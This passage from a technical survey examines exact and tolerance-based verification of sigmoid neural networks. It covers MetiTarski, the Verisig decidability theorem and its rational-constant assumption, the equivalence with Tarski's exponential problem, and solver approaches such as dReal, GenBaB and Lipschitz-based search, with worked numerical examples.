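12 − 14.2·e^(−0.318x) + (3.25·cos 1.16x − 0.155·sin 1.16x)·e^(−1.34x) > 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2,

which MetiTarski proved in 25 seconds. Bridge and Paulson give one from electronics, where an inequality about the correctness of a Chua circuit took 9.5 seconds. Other problems concern Nichols plots, a graphical method for checking that a control system is stable. MetiTarski proved many of these in under a second.

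MetiTarski has no support for the discrete part of a hybrid system, so other software has to handle that. In *MetiTarski's Menagerie of Cooperating Systems* (2013), Paulson describes a program by William Denman that turns differential equations into a finite model whose states stand for regions of the continuous system. MetiTarski identifies states that can never occur, and the program removes them. This use suits an incomplete prover because a failed proof leaves an unnecessary state in the model, which makes the model larger but not wrong.

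Denman and Muñoz (2014), in *Automated Real Proving in PVS via MetiTarski*, connected MetiTarski to PVS, an interactive proof system that NASA uses to verify air traffic software. Users can run a command to send MetiTarski an inequality that PVS cannot easily handle. If MetiTarski proves it, PVS accepts the result; otherwise, the user gets the inequality back unchanged. In a test on 14 lemmas, the command was about 18 times faster on average than PVS's own strategy based on interval arithmetic. The proof of one lemma about aircraft trajectories took 37 seconds and made 171 calls to MetiTarski, including one with 13 variables, well above the usual limit. However, the inequality that Denman and Muñoz print from this lemma, which has nine variables, contains only polynomials, so MetiTarski had no functions to replace in it.

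### Who checks the proofs

PVS's own strategy produces a proof that PVS can check step by step, whereas with the MetiTarski command, PVS accepts the answer without checking it. MetiTarski writes machine-readable proofs that list every resolution step, but anyone relying on the result must also trust the bounds, the arithmetic simplification and the polynomial procedure.

The bounds were once a weakness. Paulson admits that in the early days some were checked only by looking at their graphs, and the release notes record the resulting errors. Version 1.0 corrected serious errors in the upper bounds for the exponential, and version 1.6 corrected a file in which the lower bounds for the logarithm were identical to the upper bounds. Version 1.9 fixed a fault in the program itself that had led it to prove a false theorem.

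Paulson has since proved all the upper and lower bounds in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step. For the third approximant of e^x, taking logarithms of both sides leaves a difference without exponentials, and its derivative is

x⁶/((120 − 60x + 12x² − x³)(120 + 60x + 12x² + x³)).

This is positive for 0 < x < 4.64. The difference is zero at x = 0, so it is positive throughout that range and the approximant is above e^x. The exact procedures also remove exponentials by differentiating, but in MetiTarski this happens only once, in the proofs of its axioms, and the prover then does only algebra.

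A MetiTarski proof depends on the polynomial procedure reporting that no point satisfies certain conditions, and nobody has found an efficient way to check that answer. When the conditions can be satisfied, the procedure can give a point as evidence. Paulson compares it to a program that reports whether a large number is prime. If the program finds a factor, anyone can check it by multiplication, but a report that the number is prime has to be trusted or proved again from scratch. In 2012 Bridge and Paulson knew of no independent checker for MetiTarski's proofs. They inspected suspicious ones by hand and compared results from month to month. PVS users can disable the MetiTarski command for software certification, where outside tools may not be allowed.

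### State of the software

The University of Cambridge's *The MetiTarski Theorem Prover* page offers version 2.4, released on 21 October 2014, which added more than 30,000 problems from Denman's doctoral research. MetiTarski has supported the hyperbolic tangent since version 1.4, so users can express the sigmoid in a network as σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. They can also add axioms that bound the sigmoid directly, but a false axiom would make the resulting proofs worthless.

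Paulson's *Downloading MetiTarski*, last revised in October 2022, describes the program as experimental research software that takes some effort to build, and points to a public repository with the source code and pre-release versions. Researchers have continued to find uses for MetiTarski, and its project page lists a 2022 paper by Samuel Coward, Paulson, Theo Drane and Emiliano Morini on verifying fixed-point and floating-point algorithms with an automatic theorem prover. Paulson wrote the same year that MetiTarski had not caught on the way Isabelle had, that the small number of variables was perhaps its most serious limitation, and that this kind of research no longer seemed to attract funding.

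## Which small sigmoid networks can be decided without any conjecture?

Polynomial bounds can prove that a network's output stays below a limit only if their error is smaller than the margin between the output and the limit. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids and rational weights, an exact method works for any margin, even zero. It replaces the exponentials of the inputs with new variables, which turns the query into a polynomial one.

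### Turning exponentials into monomials

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) published a theorem of this kind in *Verisig*. They wanted to verify machines controlled by a neural network, such as a quadrotor, and first asked whether questions about the network alone are decidable. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, inputs restricted to a box, and properties expressed as polynomial formulas in the outputs.

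The neuron σ(2x₁ − 3x₂ + b) shows how the proof works. With z₁ = e^x₁ and z₂ = e^x₂, the exponential of its pre-activation is e^b·z₁²/z₂³, so the neuron outputs

e^b·z₁² / (e^b·z₁² + z₂³).

The variables now occur only in monomials. If the weights are fractions, dividing the inputs by a common multiple d of the denominators first makes all the exponents whole numbers. Since the exponential is increasing, an input range from α to β becomes a range from e^(α/d) to e^(β/d). The query is then polynomial except for the numbers e^b, e^(α/d) and e^(β/d), which the theorem assumes are all rational.

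That assumption is very restrictive. By Lindemann's theorem, e^b is transcendental for every non-zero rational b, so the theorem covers only one rational bias, 0. The same applies to the ends of the box, so no box with two different rational ends qualifies. Even a single neuron σ(x) with x between 0 and 1 falls outside the theorem as stated. The abstract of *Verisig* omits the assumption, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) also omits it when citing the result.

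### Moving the biases to fit

Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because a small change to the network is enough to satisfy it. Numbers whose exponentials are rational lie arbitrarily close to every real number. For example, a bias of 1 could be replaced with ln(19/7), which is about 0.9985.

The answer for the altered network applies to the original only if the margin is large enough. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so moving a neuron's bias by δ changes the network's output by at most δ/4 times the magnitude of that neuron's output weight.

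The two-neuron network from the start, 2σ(x) − σ(2x − 1) with x between 0 and 1 and a limit of 3/4, shows how this can go wrong. Let us replace the bias −1 with −ln c, so that c = e gives back the original. With z = e^x, the output reaches at least 3/4 exactly when

z³ − 7z² + 5cz − 3c ≥ 0.

The discriminant of this cubic is −4c(c − 3)(125c − 343). It is negative for positive c below 343/125 = 2.744, so the cubic then has only one real root. The original network has c = e ≈ 2.718, which is in this range. At the right-hand end of the interval, z = e, the cubic equals e(e − 3)(e + 1), which is negative. The single root therefore lies beyond the interval, and the network stays below 3/4.

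Choosing c = 11/4 corresponds to a bias of about −1.0116. At z = 7/5 the cubic then equals 0.024, so the altered network exceeds the limit. Changing one bias by little more than one percent has reversed the answer, whereas c = 19/7 would have given the right one. To know which replacement is safe, we need a lower bound on the margin. The margin here is about 0.0023, so shifting the bias by less than 0.009 does not change the answer. If the maximum equals the limit exactly, no shift is small enough to be safe in general.

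But the calculation settled the original network without requiring c to be rational. It used only the bounds e < 343/125 and e < 3, and a few digits of e are enough to check both.

### Keeping the rational biases

The same idea removes the assumption from the theorem. Let D be a common denominator of all the weights and biases in the hidden layer, and set

z_i = e^(x_i/D) and c = e^(1/D).

The exponential of a pre-activation w·x + b is then a product of powers of the z_i and c, whose exponents are the integers D·w_i and D·b. For example, for the neuron σ(x₁/2 − x₂/3 + 1/4), D is 12 and the exponential is z₁⁶·z₂⁻⁴·c³. Multiplying by the positive denominators turns every statement about the outputs into polynomial equations and inequalities in the z_i and c.

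The input region becomes polynomial too, because any rational linear condition on the inputs can be multiplied by a whole number to clear its denominators, then divided by D and exponentiated on both sides. In the example, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5 becomes z₁²·z₂ ≤ c⁵, and x₁ ≤ 3/5 becomes z₁⁵ ≤ c³.

The query is now a polynomial sentence that contains one transcendental constant, e^(1/D), and the method of Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti decides such sentences. We can therefore decide, without any conjecture, whether the outputs of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids and rational weights and biases satisfy a polynomial property over a rational box of inputs. The short version of the *Verisig* result, which omits the assumption, is therefore correct for networks with rational weights.

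Using the least common denominator also keeps the exponents smaller. Ivanov and colleagues multiply all the denominators together, which can give 10⁶⁰ for twenty weights with three decimal places. The least common denominator of those weights is at most 1,000.

The derivation covers more than limits on a single output:

- The input region can be any combination of linear conditions, bounded or not.
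- A query can compare two inputs of the same network. One example is whether two inputs that differ by at most 1/10 in every coordinate can ever give outputs that differ by more than 1/5. Another is whether raising x₁ can ever lower the output.
- A query can compare two networks on the same input, for example to check that a smaller network always stays within 1/100 of the one it replaces.
- "For all" and "there exists" can alternate, because x_i runs through all real numbers exactly when z_i runs through all positive ones.

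Hyperbolic tangents are allowed as well, since tanh x = 2σ(2x) − 1.

The biases and the limits on the inputs can be irrational, as long as they are algebraic. For example, biases of 1 and √2 lead to two constants, e^(1/D) and e^(√2/D). The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that a polynomial in these constants with integer coefficients is zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Irrational weights can be a problem, because no choice of z makes both e^x and e^(√2·x) monomials in z.

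### A property that fails by 0.00014

The network h(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) has two hidden neurons and no biases. Suppose we want to decide whether

h(x) ≤ 3/20 for all x.

Testing the network at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would suggest that the property holds. The two largest values at these points are about 0.14974, at x = 1, and 0.14999, at x = 1.1.

For the exact answer, let z = e^x. Then σ(2x) = z²/(1 + z²) and σ(x) = z/(1 + z), so

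h = z(z − 1)/((1 + z)(1 + z²)).

The denominator is positive, so h exceeds 3/20 exactly when 20z(z − 1) > 3(1 + z)(1 + z²). Collecting the terms and factoring gives

(z − 3)(3z² − 8z − 1) < 0.

The only positive root of the second factor is (4 + √19)/3, about 2.786. The product is therefore negative for z between 2.786 and 3, which means x between about 1.025 and 1.099. The property fails there and holds everywhere else. At the upper end, where x = ln 3, the network outputs exactly 9/10 − 3/4 = 3/20.

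We can also find the exact maximum. Setting the derivative of h to zero gives z⁴ − 2z³ − 2z² − 2z + 1 = 0. Dividing by z² and writing w for z + 1/z turns this into w² − 2w − 4 = 0, so w = 1 + √5. The maximum is

√((5√5 − 11)/8) ≈ 0.15014,

at x ≈ 1.061, and it exceeds 3/20 by about 0.00014.

If we use this number as the limit instead of 3/20, the property is true, with equality at one point. We can still prove it with the substitution and ordinary polynomial arithmetic, but not by numerical evaluation.

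Since h has no biases, the constant c first appears in the input region. For x between 0 and 1, z runs from 1 to e, and the property holds because e is smaller than 2.786. For x between 0 and 1.1, D = 1 still works for the weights, but the upper limit on x becomes z¹⁰ ≤ e¹¹. This allows z up to about 3.004, so the property fails.

### When the property mentions the inputs

In all these queries, the conditions on the inputs were linear and separate from those on the outputs. A property such as h(x) ≤ x/4 relates the output to the input, so it contains both x and e^x. Replacing e^x with z still leaves an x, and x = ln z is not a polynomial condition.

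The procedure for one exponentiated variable can still decide such a property if all the pre-activations are rational multiples of a single linear expression t = w·x + b. The exponentiated variable is then a suitable fraction of t, and the property may contain any polynomial in the inputs and outputs. This works for h, whose pre-activations are x and 2x, and for a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and pre-activations x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.

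For x ≥ 0, the property h(x) ≤ x/4 is another tangent inequality with contact at 0, and it also has a short proof by hand. The formula for h in terms of z can be rearranged to

h(x) = tanh(x/2)/(2 cosh x).

For x ≥ 0, tanh(x/2) is at most x/2 and cosh x is at least 1, so h(x) is at most x/4.

Two neurons with unrelated biases are enough to leave this class. Take a network with one input x and the two outputs y₁ = σ(x) and y₂ = σ(x + 1), and ask whether some x satisfies

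x·y₁(1 − y₂) = y₂(1 − y₁) and y₁ = q/(1 + q)

for a given positive rational number q. Since y₁/(1 − y₁) = e^x and y₂/(1 − y₂) = e^(x+1), the first equation says that x·e^x = e^(x+1), which forces x = e. The second then says that e^e = q. The query is therefore true exactly when e^e equals q.

Lindemann's theorem does not help, because it applies only to algebraic exponents and e is transcendental. Schanuel's conjecture, in the form that D'Aquino and Eterović state it, would settle the question. Applied to 1 and e, it implies that e and e^e are not related by any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so e^e would be transcendental and the query false for every q. Without the conjecture, computing digits of e^e ≈ 15.1543 can rule out any q that differs from it, but the computation is not guaranteed to end.

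### A second hidden layer

With two hidden layers, this difficulty can arise even without a search over inputs. For example, the network σ(σ(x)) does not output exactly 27/40 at x = 1, because its output there is about 0.67504. But a general method for such comparisons has to handle the exponential of σ(1) = e/(1 + e). This exponent is transcendental, so Lindemann's theorem again does not apply. With one hidden layer, the output at a rational input contains only exponentials of rational numbers, which are all powers of a single number c.

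Nested root isolation can be applied to networks with one input and any number of layers, and it needs Schanuel's conjecture only to guarantee that it stops. For networks with several inputs and several layers, Ivanov and colleagues rely on Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem, so decidability again depends on the conjecture.

Some networks with two hidden layers can still be decided without any conjecture. This is true when the first layer has rational weights and no biases, the pre-activations in the second layer are all rational multiples of one expression u, and the property involves only the outputs. Replacing e^(x_i/D) with z_i then makes u a ratio of polynomials in the z_i, so e^u is the only exponential left and the one-variable procedure applies.

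An example is the network σ(8h(x) − 1), with the limit 11/20. The sigmoid is increasing, so the output is largest where h is, and there the second layer's pre-activation is

8·√((5√5 − 11)/8) − 1 ≈ 0.2011.

The sigmoid reaches 11/20 at ln(11/9) ≈ 0.2007, so the network exceeds its limit very slightly. The two numbers could not have been equal, because one is algebraic and the other, ln(11/9), is transcendental.

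A rational bias in the first layer, or an input region with non-zero rational ends, would put a power of e into the coefficients of u. The procedure would then have to compare a number built from e with the logarithm of a rational number. Schanuel's conjecture implies that these two numbers differ, except in trivial cases, but Lindemann's theorem does not.

The table shows which procedure applies to each query. All weights here are rational, and each query is whether some input breaks the property.

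| Network | What the property may contain | Procedure | Needs a conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, algebraic biases | Polynomials in the outputs; separate linear conditions on the inputs | Polynomial elimination with constants such as e^(1/D) | No |
| One hidden layer, all pre-activations multiples of one linear expression | Polynomials in inputs and outputs together | One exponentiated variable | No |
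| Two hidden layers, no biases in the first, second-layer pre-activations all multiples of one expression | Polynomials in the outputs; no non-zero limits on the inputs | One exponentiated variable | No |
| One input, any number of layers | Polynomials in input and outputs together | Nested root isolation | Only to guarantee that it stops |
| Any other sigmoid network | Polynomials in inputs and outputs together | Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm | Yes |

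### Networks that encode Tarski's problem

Nobody has found an unconditional procedure for larger classes of networks, and a theorem by Isac and colleagues explains why. It covers networks that may combine four kinds of neuron: sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which is the most common activation function, and the much rarer NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + ReLU(x)). An algorithm that decides every verification query about such networks exists if and only if the theory of the reals with exponentiation is decidable, so verifying them is exactly as hard as Tarski's exponential problem.

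One direction translates a query into an exponential sentence, as described at the start. The other turns an arbitrary exponential sentence into queries about networks. This is harder because a network's weights are fixed, so the network can multiply an unknown only by a constant. The properties in the construction contain only linear equations and inequalities, so they cannot multiply two unknowns either.

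The proof obtains multiplication from logarithms. A query can use the inverse of a sigmoid, because it can ask for an input a with σ(a) = x, and this a is σ⁻¹(x). For 0 < x < 1, the inverses satisfy

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

The first term is ln x − ln(1 − x), the second is ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x), and NLReLU contributes ln(1 + x), so the sum is ln x. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). A query that can express logarithms can also express c = a·b for positive numbers by requiring ln c = ln a + ln b, with separate cases for zero and negative numbers. It can express the exponential too, because y = eˣ is equivalent to x = ln y.

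A verification query contains only "there exists", while Tarski's problem allows any mixture of quantifiers. By Wilkie's theorem, every formula in Tarski's problem has an equivalent formula with only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding it. They therefore use a result of Macintyre and Wilkie about the function e^(1/(1+x²)), whose exponent lies between 0 and 1. For formulas with this function in place of e^x, an algorithm can find the equivalent, and a decision procedure for these formulas would also yield one for formulas with e^x.

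*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a version that avoids this detour. It allows properties with any mixture of quantifiers, so the translation can go formula by formula in both directions.

### Sigmoids without the other neurons

The theorem does not cover networks that contain only sigmoids, because its proof needs NLReLU. Isac and colleagues aim to remove this function in future work and suggest combining decision procedures for separate theories. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) needs only the sigmoid, but its result is about training rather than verification. It shows that deciding whether some choice of weights solves a given training problem is equivalent in difficulty to deciding exponential sentences with only "there exists". Training multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron outputs, and a verification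 query lacks such products because its weights are fixed.

The sigmoid is enough for verification too if the property may contain polynomials in the inputs and outputs together. The property can then express multiplication, and y/(1 − y) equals e^a when y = σ(a). The rest of the proof is unchanged.

A longer derivation shows that linear properties are also enough, provided that they can compare inputs with outputs. The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled sigmoid, so the first two terms of the formula for ln x are still available. In terms of the sigmoid alone, they give

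σ⁻¹(u) − σ⁻¹((1 + u)/2) = ln(u/(1 + u)) for 0 < u < 1.

A query can now ask for a number w between 0 and 1 with

ln(w/(1 + w)) = ln(u/(1 + u)) − ln 3,

where ln 3 is the input at which the sigmoid equals 3/4. Solving for w gives w = u/(3 + 2u), and therefore

(1 − 2w)/3 = 1/(3 + 2u).

The left-hand side is linear in w, so a query can express 1/t for any number t = 3 + 2u between 3 and 5.

Reciprocals lead to squares. For t between 3 and 4, the number 60·(1/t − 1/(t + 1)) equals 60/(t² + t), which again lies between 3 and 5. Its reciprocal is (t² + t)/60, and multiplying by 60 and subtracting t leaves t². Squares in turn lead to products. If a and b are between −1/4 and 1/4, then

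2ab = (7/2 + a + b)² − (7/2 + a)² − (7/2 + b)² + (7/2)²,

and all the numbers to be squared lie between 3 and 4. Rescaling extends this to any fixed bounded range. The query can represent larger numbers as fractions whose numerators and denominators are between −1 and 1.

This is enough for the formulas of Macintyre and Wilkie, because the exponent 1/(1 + x²) always lies between 0 and 1. The query can express its exponential with a sigmoid and a bounded product. All the sigmoids in this construction act directly on inputs, so they form a single hidden layer.

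All queries about one hidden layer of sigmoids can therefore be decided without any conjecture if no linear conditions link inputs to outputs. If such conditions are allowed, deciding every query is as hard as Tarski's problem. Adding a few ReLU neurons to the hidden layer makes the problem this hard even without such conditions. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, these neurons can copy an input to the output, so a property of the outputs alone can compare that input with the sigmoids.

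### Fixed sizes and tolerances

Neither equivalence applies to networks of a fixed small size. Longer exponential sentences need networks with more neurons, so a procedure for, say, all networks with up to ten neurons would not have to solve Tarski's problem. It might still have to settle questions such as whether e^e is rational, which took only two neurons to express. Equivalence with an open problem also leaves open whether verification is decidable. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every query in this section is decidable.

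Allowing a tolerance removes the obstacle. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, write that exact verification with smooth activation functions still depends on unproved hypotheses, so they study a version with a tolerance δ. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between, so the algorithm never has to recognise an exact tie. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks with at most six neurons per layer. An algorithm can therefore check a suitable input quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem in NP. The networks in the proof can have many layers, so limiting the width alone does not make verification easy.

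## How large a sigmoid network can exact or nearly exact tools handle?

For one hidden layer, the substitution z = e^(x/D), where D is the common denominator of the weights and biases, turns a query about the outputs into a polynomial one, but the polynomial can have a high degree. If the weights have two decimal places, D is 100, and a weight of 1.37 becomes the exponent 137. Ten neurons with weights of this size have ten sigmoid denominators, and multiplying them out gives a polynomial of degree 1,370. Even a network with simple behavior can produce a high degree, because the degree depends mainly on how precisely the weights are written.

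### How weights turn into degrees

Trained networks usually store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Between 1 and 2, these are multiples of 2⁻²³, so a weight just above 1 becomes an exponent of about 8.4 million. Small weights can make the exponents even larger because all the weights share one denominator D. A weight near 0.01 is a multiple of 2⁻³⁰, so it can turn a weight of 1 elsewhere in the network into an exponent of about a billion.

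With several inputs, the degree also grows during cylindrical algebraic decomposition, because eliminating a variable can square it. The table shows how high the degree can get with ten neurons once only one variable is left.

| Inputs | Weights up to 1.4, one decimal | Weights up to 1.37, two decimals | 32-bit weights near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 1,370 | 8.4 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 19,600 | 1.9 × 10⁶ | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ |
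| 3 | 3.8 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹² | 5.0 × 10³¹ |

These are worst cases for networks without biases. Biases introduce the constant e^(1/D). If the elimination treats this constant as another variable, the network moves down a row.

Rounding the weights lowers the degree but changes the network. Going from two decimals to one moves each weight by up to 0.05. For an input between −1 and 1 and output weights of 1, ten neurons can shift the output by as much as 10 · 0.05/4 = 0.125, which is more than most margins. This change doesn't matter if the rounded network is the one people will use. In a network with 8-bit weights, for instance, every weight may be a common scale times a whole number between −128 and 127, so no exponent exceeds 128.

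With one input, a high degree is less of an obstacle than it looks, because clearing the fractions in an output limit gives a polynomial with at most one term for each subset of the neurons. Ten neurons therefore give at most 1,024 terms, whatever their weights, though twenty can give over a million. Dividing by one term and differentiating removes that term, as in Strzeboński's treatment of sparse polynomials, so with ten neurons there are at most 1,023 roots to isolate.

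Exact decisions therefore look realistic for one input and perhaps ten to fifteen neurons. For two inputs, I would put the limit at three or four neurons whose weights have one decimal place, and for three inputs at two or three neurons with small whole-number weights. I estimated these limits from the degrees and from QEPCAD's trouble beyond three variables, not from measurements on networks.

The main experimental comparisons do not measure how large a sigmoid network Redlog, Mathematica or MetiTarski can handle. None of the three is among the 13 competing tools reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), or among the methods that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested on sigmoid and tanh networks in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. In 2023, Isac and colleagues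 wrote that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer for networks with smooth activation functions in general.

### Three ways to relax exactness

Several general-purpose solvers accept exponentials directly and avoid the large exponents. They search for values that satisfy all the conditions of a query. For a network, those conditions describe a violation of the property being checked, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

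dReal and iSAT3 both work with boxes of possible values. They evaluate each condition with interval arithmetic, discard the parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, and split what remains. The network h(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), whose maximum is about 0.15014, shows why they have to split. For x between 1 and 1.1, σ(2x) lies between 0.881 and 0.900 and σ(x) between 0.731 and 0.750. Subtracting the intervals puts h between 0.131 and 0.169, although it really varies by only about 0.0004. To prove that h stays below 0.1505, a solver that uses nothing else needs pieces less than 0.002 wide near the maximum.

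When dReal or iSAT3 answers "unsatisfiable", the query is proven to have no solution, but the two solvers differ in what else they can report when they stop splitting. A "δ-satisfiable" answer from dReal means that the query has a solution once every condition is loosened by at most δ. iSAT3 may instead return a small box as a candidate solution, with no guarantee that the box contains an actual solution.

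MathSAT and cvc5 use incremental linearisation. They first treat e^x as an unknown function and solve the remaining problem. Suppose the result includes x = 1 and e^x = 2. Since e is about 2.718, the solver rules this out by adding a linear constraint that holds for every x, such as e^x ≥ 2.718x. It then solves the problem again and repeats the process, adding linear bounds above and below the curve where needed. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", there is no solution. It reports "satisfiable" only when it can prove that a real solution exists, and otherwise it may return "unknown" or run until its time limit.

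### A violation smaller than the tolerance

Suppose the limit for h is 3/20 and δ is 0.001. The network exceeds this limit by 0.00014, so dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", because "unsatisfiable" would be false. If the limit is 0.1505 instead, the network is safe by a margin of about 0.00036, but dReal may still return "δ-satisfiable", because h reaches 0.1505 − 0.001. A user who sees "δ-satisfiable" therefore cannot tell whether the network is safe.

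A smaller δ separates these two cases. If δ is 0.0001 and only the limit is loosened, even the loosened query for 0.1505 has no solution, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable". Shrinking δ fails only when the limit is exactly the maximum of h and the query is for an output strictly above it. No such output exists, but the loosened query has a solution for every positive δ.

The loss is more dangerous when the tolerance is on the other side. A tool that is guaranteed to find a violation only if it exceeds 0.001 could declare h safe for the limit 3/20. To judge a guarantee with a tolerance, one therefore has to know which of the two answers the tolerance weakens.

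### Finding the largest output up to an error

Another approach, from *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), assumes that the network has a Lipschitz constant K, which means that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K·r. Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU layers all have such a constant.

For h on the interval from 0 to 2, K can be 1/2. The algorithm first evaluates h at both ends, where it is 0 and about 0.101. Since h can rise no faster than 1/2 per unit from these points, it lies below two straight lines that meet in a peak at x ≈ 1.10, at a height of about 0.55. The algorithm evaluates h there next and gets about 0.1500, already close to the maximum. Proving that no other point is much higher takes longer. The new value replaces the peak with two lower ones, and the algorithm evaluates h under the higher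 of them. It repeats this step until the highest peak is within the tolerance of the best value found. To establish the limit of 0.1505, neighbouring points near the maximum must be less than 0.0015 apart.

For several inputs, the algorithm nests one such search inside another, so the work depends mainly on the number of inputs and hardly on the number of neurons. Ruan and colleagues also let the program estimate K from the slopes computed so far, multiplied by a factor above 1. This speeds up the search, but the estimate can still be too small after finitely many points, so the resulting bound is not proven.

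One paper shows that the general problem, with an error tolerance, is NP-complete. Its proof that a program can check a "yes" quickly involves guessing which inputs to change and in what order, then optimising them one at a time. This seems doubtful, because reaching the maximum can require changing two inputs together. A simpler proof takes an input that reaches the target and rounds it to enough digits. The Lipschitz constant limits how much this changes the output, and a program can compute the exponentials closely enough to confirm that the result is within the tolerance. This proof does not work for exact queries in general, because the only solution may be a transcendental number, which is no longer a solution once rounded.

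Ruan and colleagues show that the problem is hard by translating logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input v between −1 and 1, which feeds two neurons, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). For each clause, the network adds the outputs of the neurons for its three parts. If the formula can be satisfied, some input makes every sum at least 1. If it cannot, every input makes at least one sum 0. The two cases can still be distinguished with any error tolerance below 1/2. The construction uses ReLU, but Bournez and colleagues' proof for narrow networks shows that sigmoid networks are hard in the same sense.

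Allowing a tolerance matters much more for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is decidable without a tolerance. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that the problem stays hard with a single layer and simple specifications. It also reports flaws in earlier proofs of NP-completeness, though it does not doubt the claim itself. For sigmoid networks with unrestricted properties, exact verification is as hard as Tarski's problem and may have no algorithm. Allowing a tolerance makes the problem decidable, though solving it can still take a lot of computation.

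Isac and colleagues extend the tolerant version to properties that combine several linear conditions on the outputs. They add neurons to the network until a single output shows whether the property holds. To combine a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, for example, they use

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b),

which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The enlarged network grows only in proportion to the original network and the formula. However, this output can never be positive, so even inputs that satisfy both conditions comfortably produce exactly 0. With a tolerance, "both conditions hold" and "both nearly hold" become indistinguishable. Isac and colleagues note that it would be more natural to allow an error at every neuron, and leave the relation between the two kinds of tolerance open.

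### The first experiments

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella described one of the earliest verification methods for sigmoid networks. They replaced the sigmoids with coarser linear conditions that HySAT, a predecessor of iSAT3, could check. A proof for the coarse version also holds for the network. If the solver found a counterexample that did not occur in the real network, the method refined the conditions and tried again. According to later accounts, the largest networks it could handle had about 20 hidden neurons. In 2015, Karsten Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3 on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They had to copy the network into the formula once for every control step, and the formulas quickly became too hard to solve.

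*Verisig* reached much larger networks by giving up the attempt to solve the exponential conditions directly. Ivanov and colleagues start from the equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a fixed pre-activation x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g starts at 1/2, obeys

g′ = x·g·(1 − g),

and equals σ(x) at t = 1. A layer of neurons becomes a set of such equations running for one unit of time, and the next layer starts when it ends. Flow*, a program for hybrid systems, then encloses all the values that the equations can reach. Ivanov and colleagues also considered dReach, which offers a guarantee of the dReal kind, but chose Flow* because it scaled better.

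In their first test, a network with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons drives an underpowered car up a hill. They wanted to prove that the car always reaches the top with a reward of at least 90. They divided the starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals and proved the property for 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The property is false on the remaining interval, from −0.6 to −0.59, because a run starting at −0.6 earned a reward of only 88. In the second test, a tanh network with two layers of 20 neurons steers a quadrotor along a planned path. They proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of the path for all 16 sets of starting positions, in 11 to 59 minutes per set.

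The scaling test covers only the network. Ivanov and colleagues trained networks for the car with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, and computed the possible outputs for starting positions between −0.52 and −0.5. For comparison, they enclosed each sigmoid between functions made of about 100 straight pieces and passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. This requires a yes-or-no variable for every piece, or about 128,000 for ten layers of 128 neurons. Gurobi was faster on small networks and on wide networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while *Verisig*'s grew linearly. Gurobi's times were also erratic. In one series, the nine-layer network took far less time than the eight-layer one.

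A network with ten layers of 128 neurons is far larger than any exact procedure can handle, but the question was also much easier. The car's initial velocity was fixed at 0, so the inputs formed a line segment of length 0.02. An enclosure of the outputs also proves a property only if it stays within the limit, including its error.

### Straight lines and splitting

The strongest current tools enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. Bounds from the earlier layers confine a pre-activation to some interval, say from 0 to 2. On this interval, the chord between the curve's endpoints lies below the sigmoid, and the tangent at x = 1 lies above it. Combining such lines layer by layer produces a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output, and its extreme values over a box are easy to compute. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications and additions, which graphics processors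 do quickly.

If the bound is too weak, the tool splits a neuron's input interval and treats the parts separately, a strategy called branch and bound. Between 0 and 2, the chord and the tangent are up to 0.047 apart. After a split at 1, new lines on each half are at most 0.012 apart. Branch and bound first became standard for ReLU networks, where a single split at 0 makes a neuron exactly linear, whereas no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid exactly linear.

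Shi and colleagues developed a version for general non-linear functions, GenBaB. Before verification, it computes the best splitting points for many possible intervals and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 seconds for a tanh network. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing bounds from the first pass instead of recomputing them.

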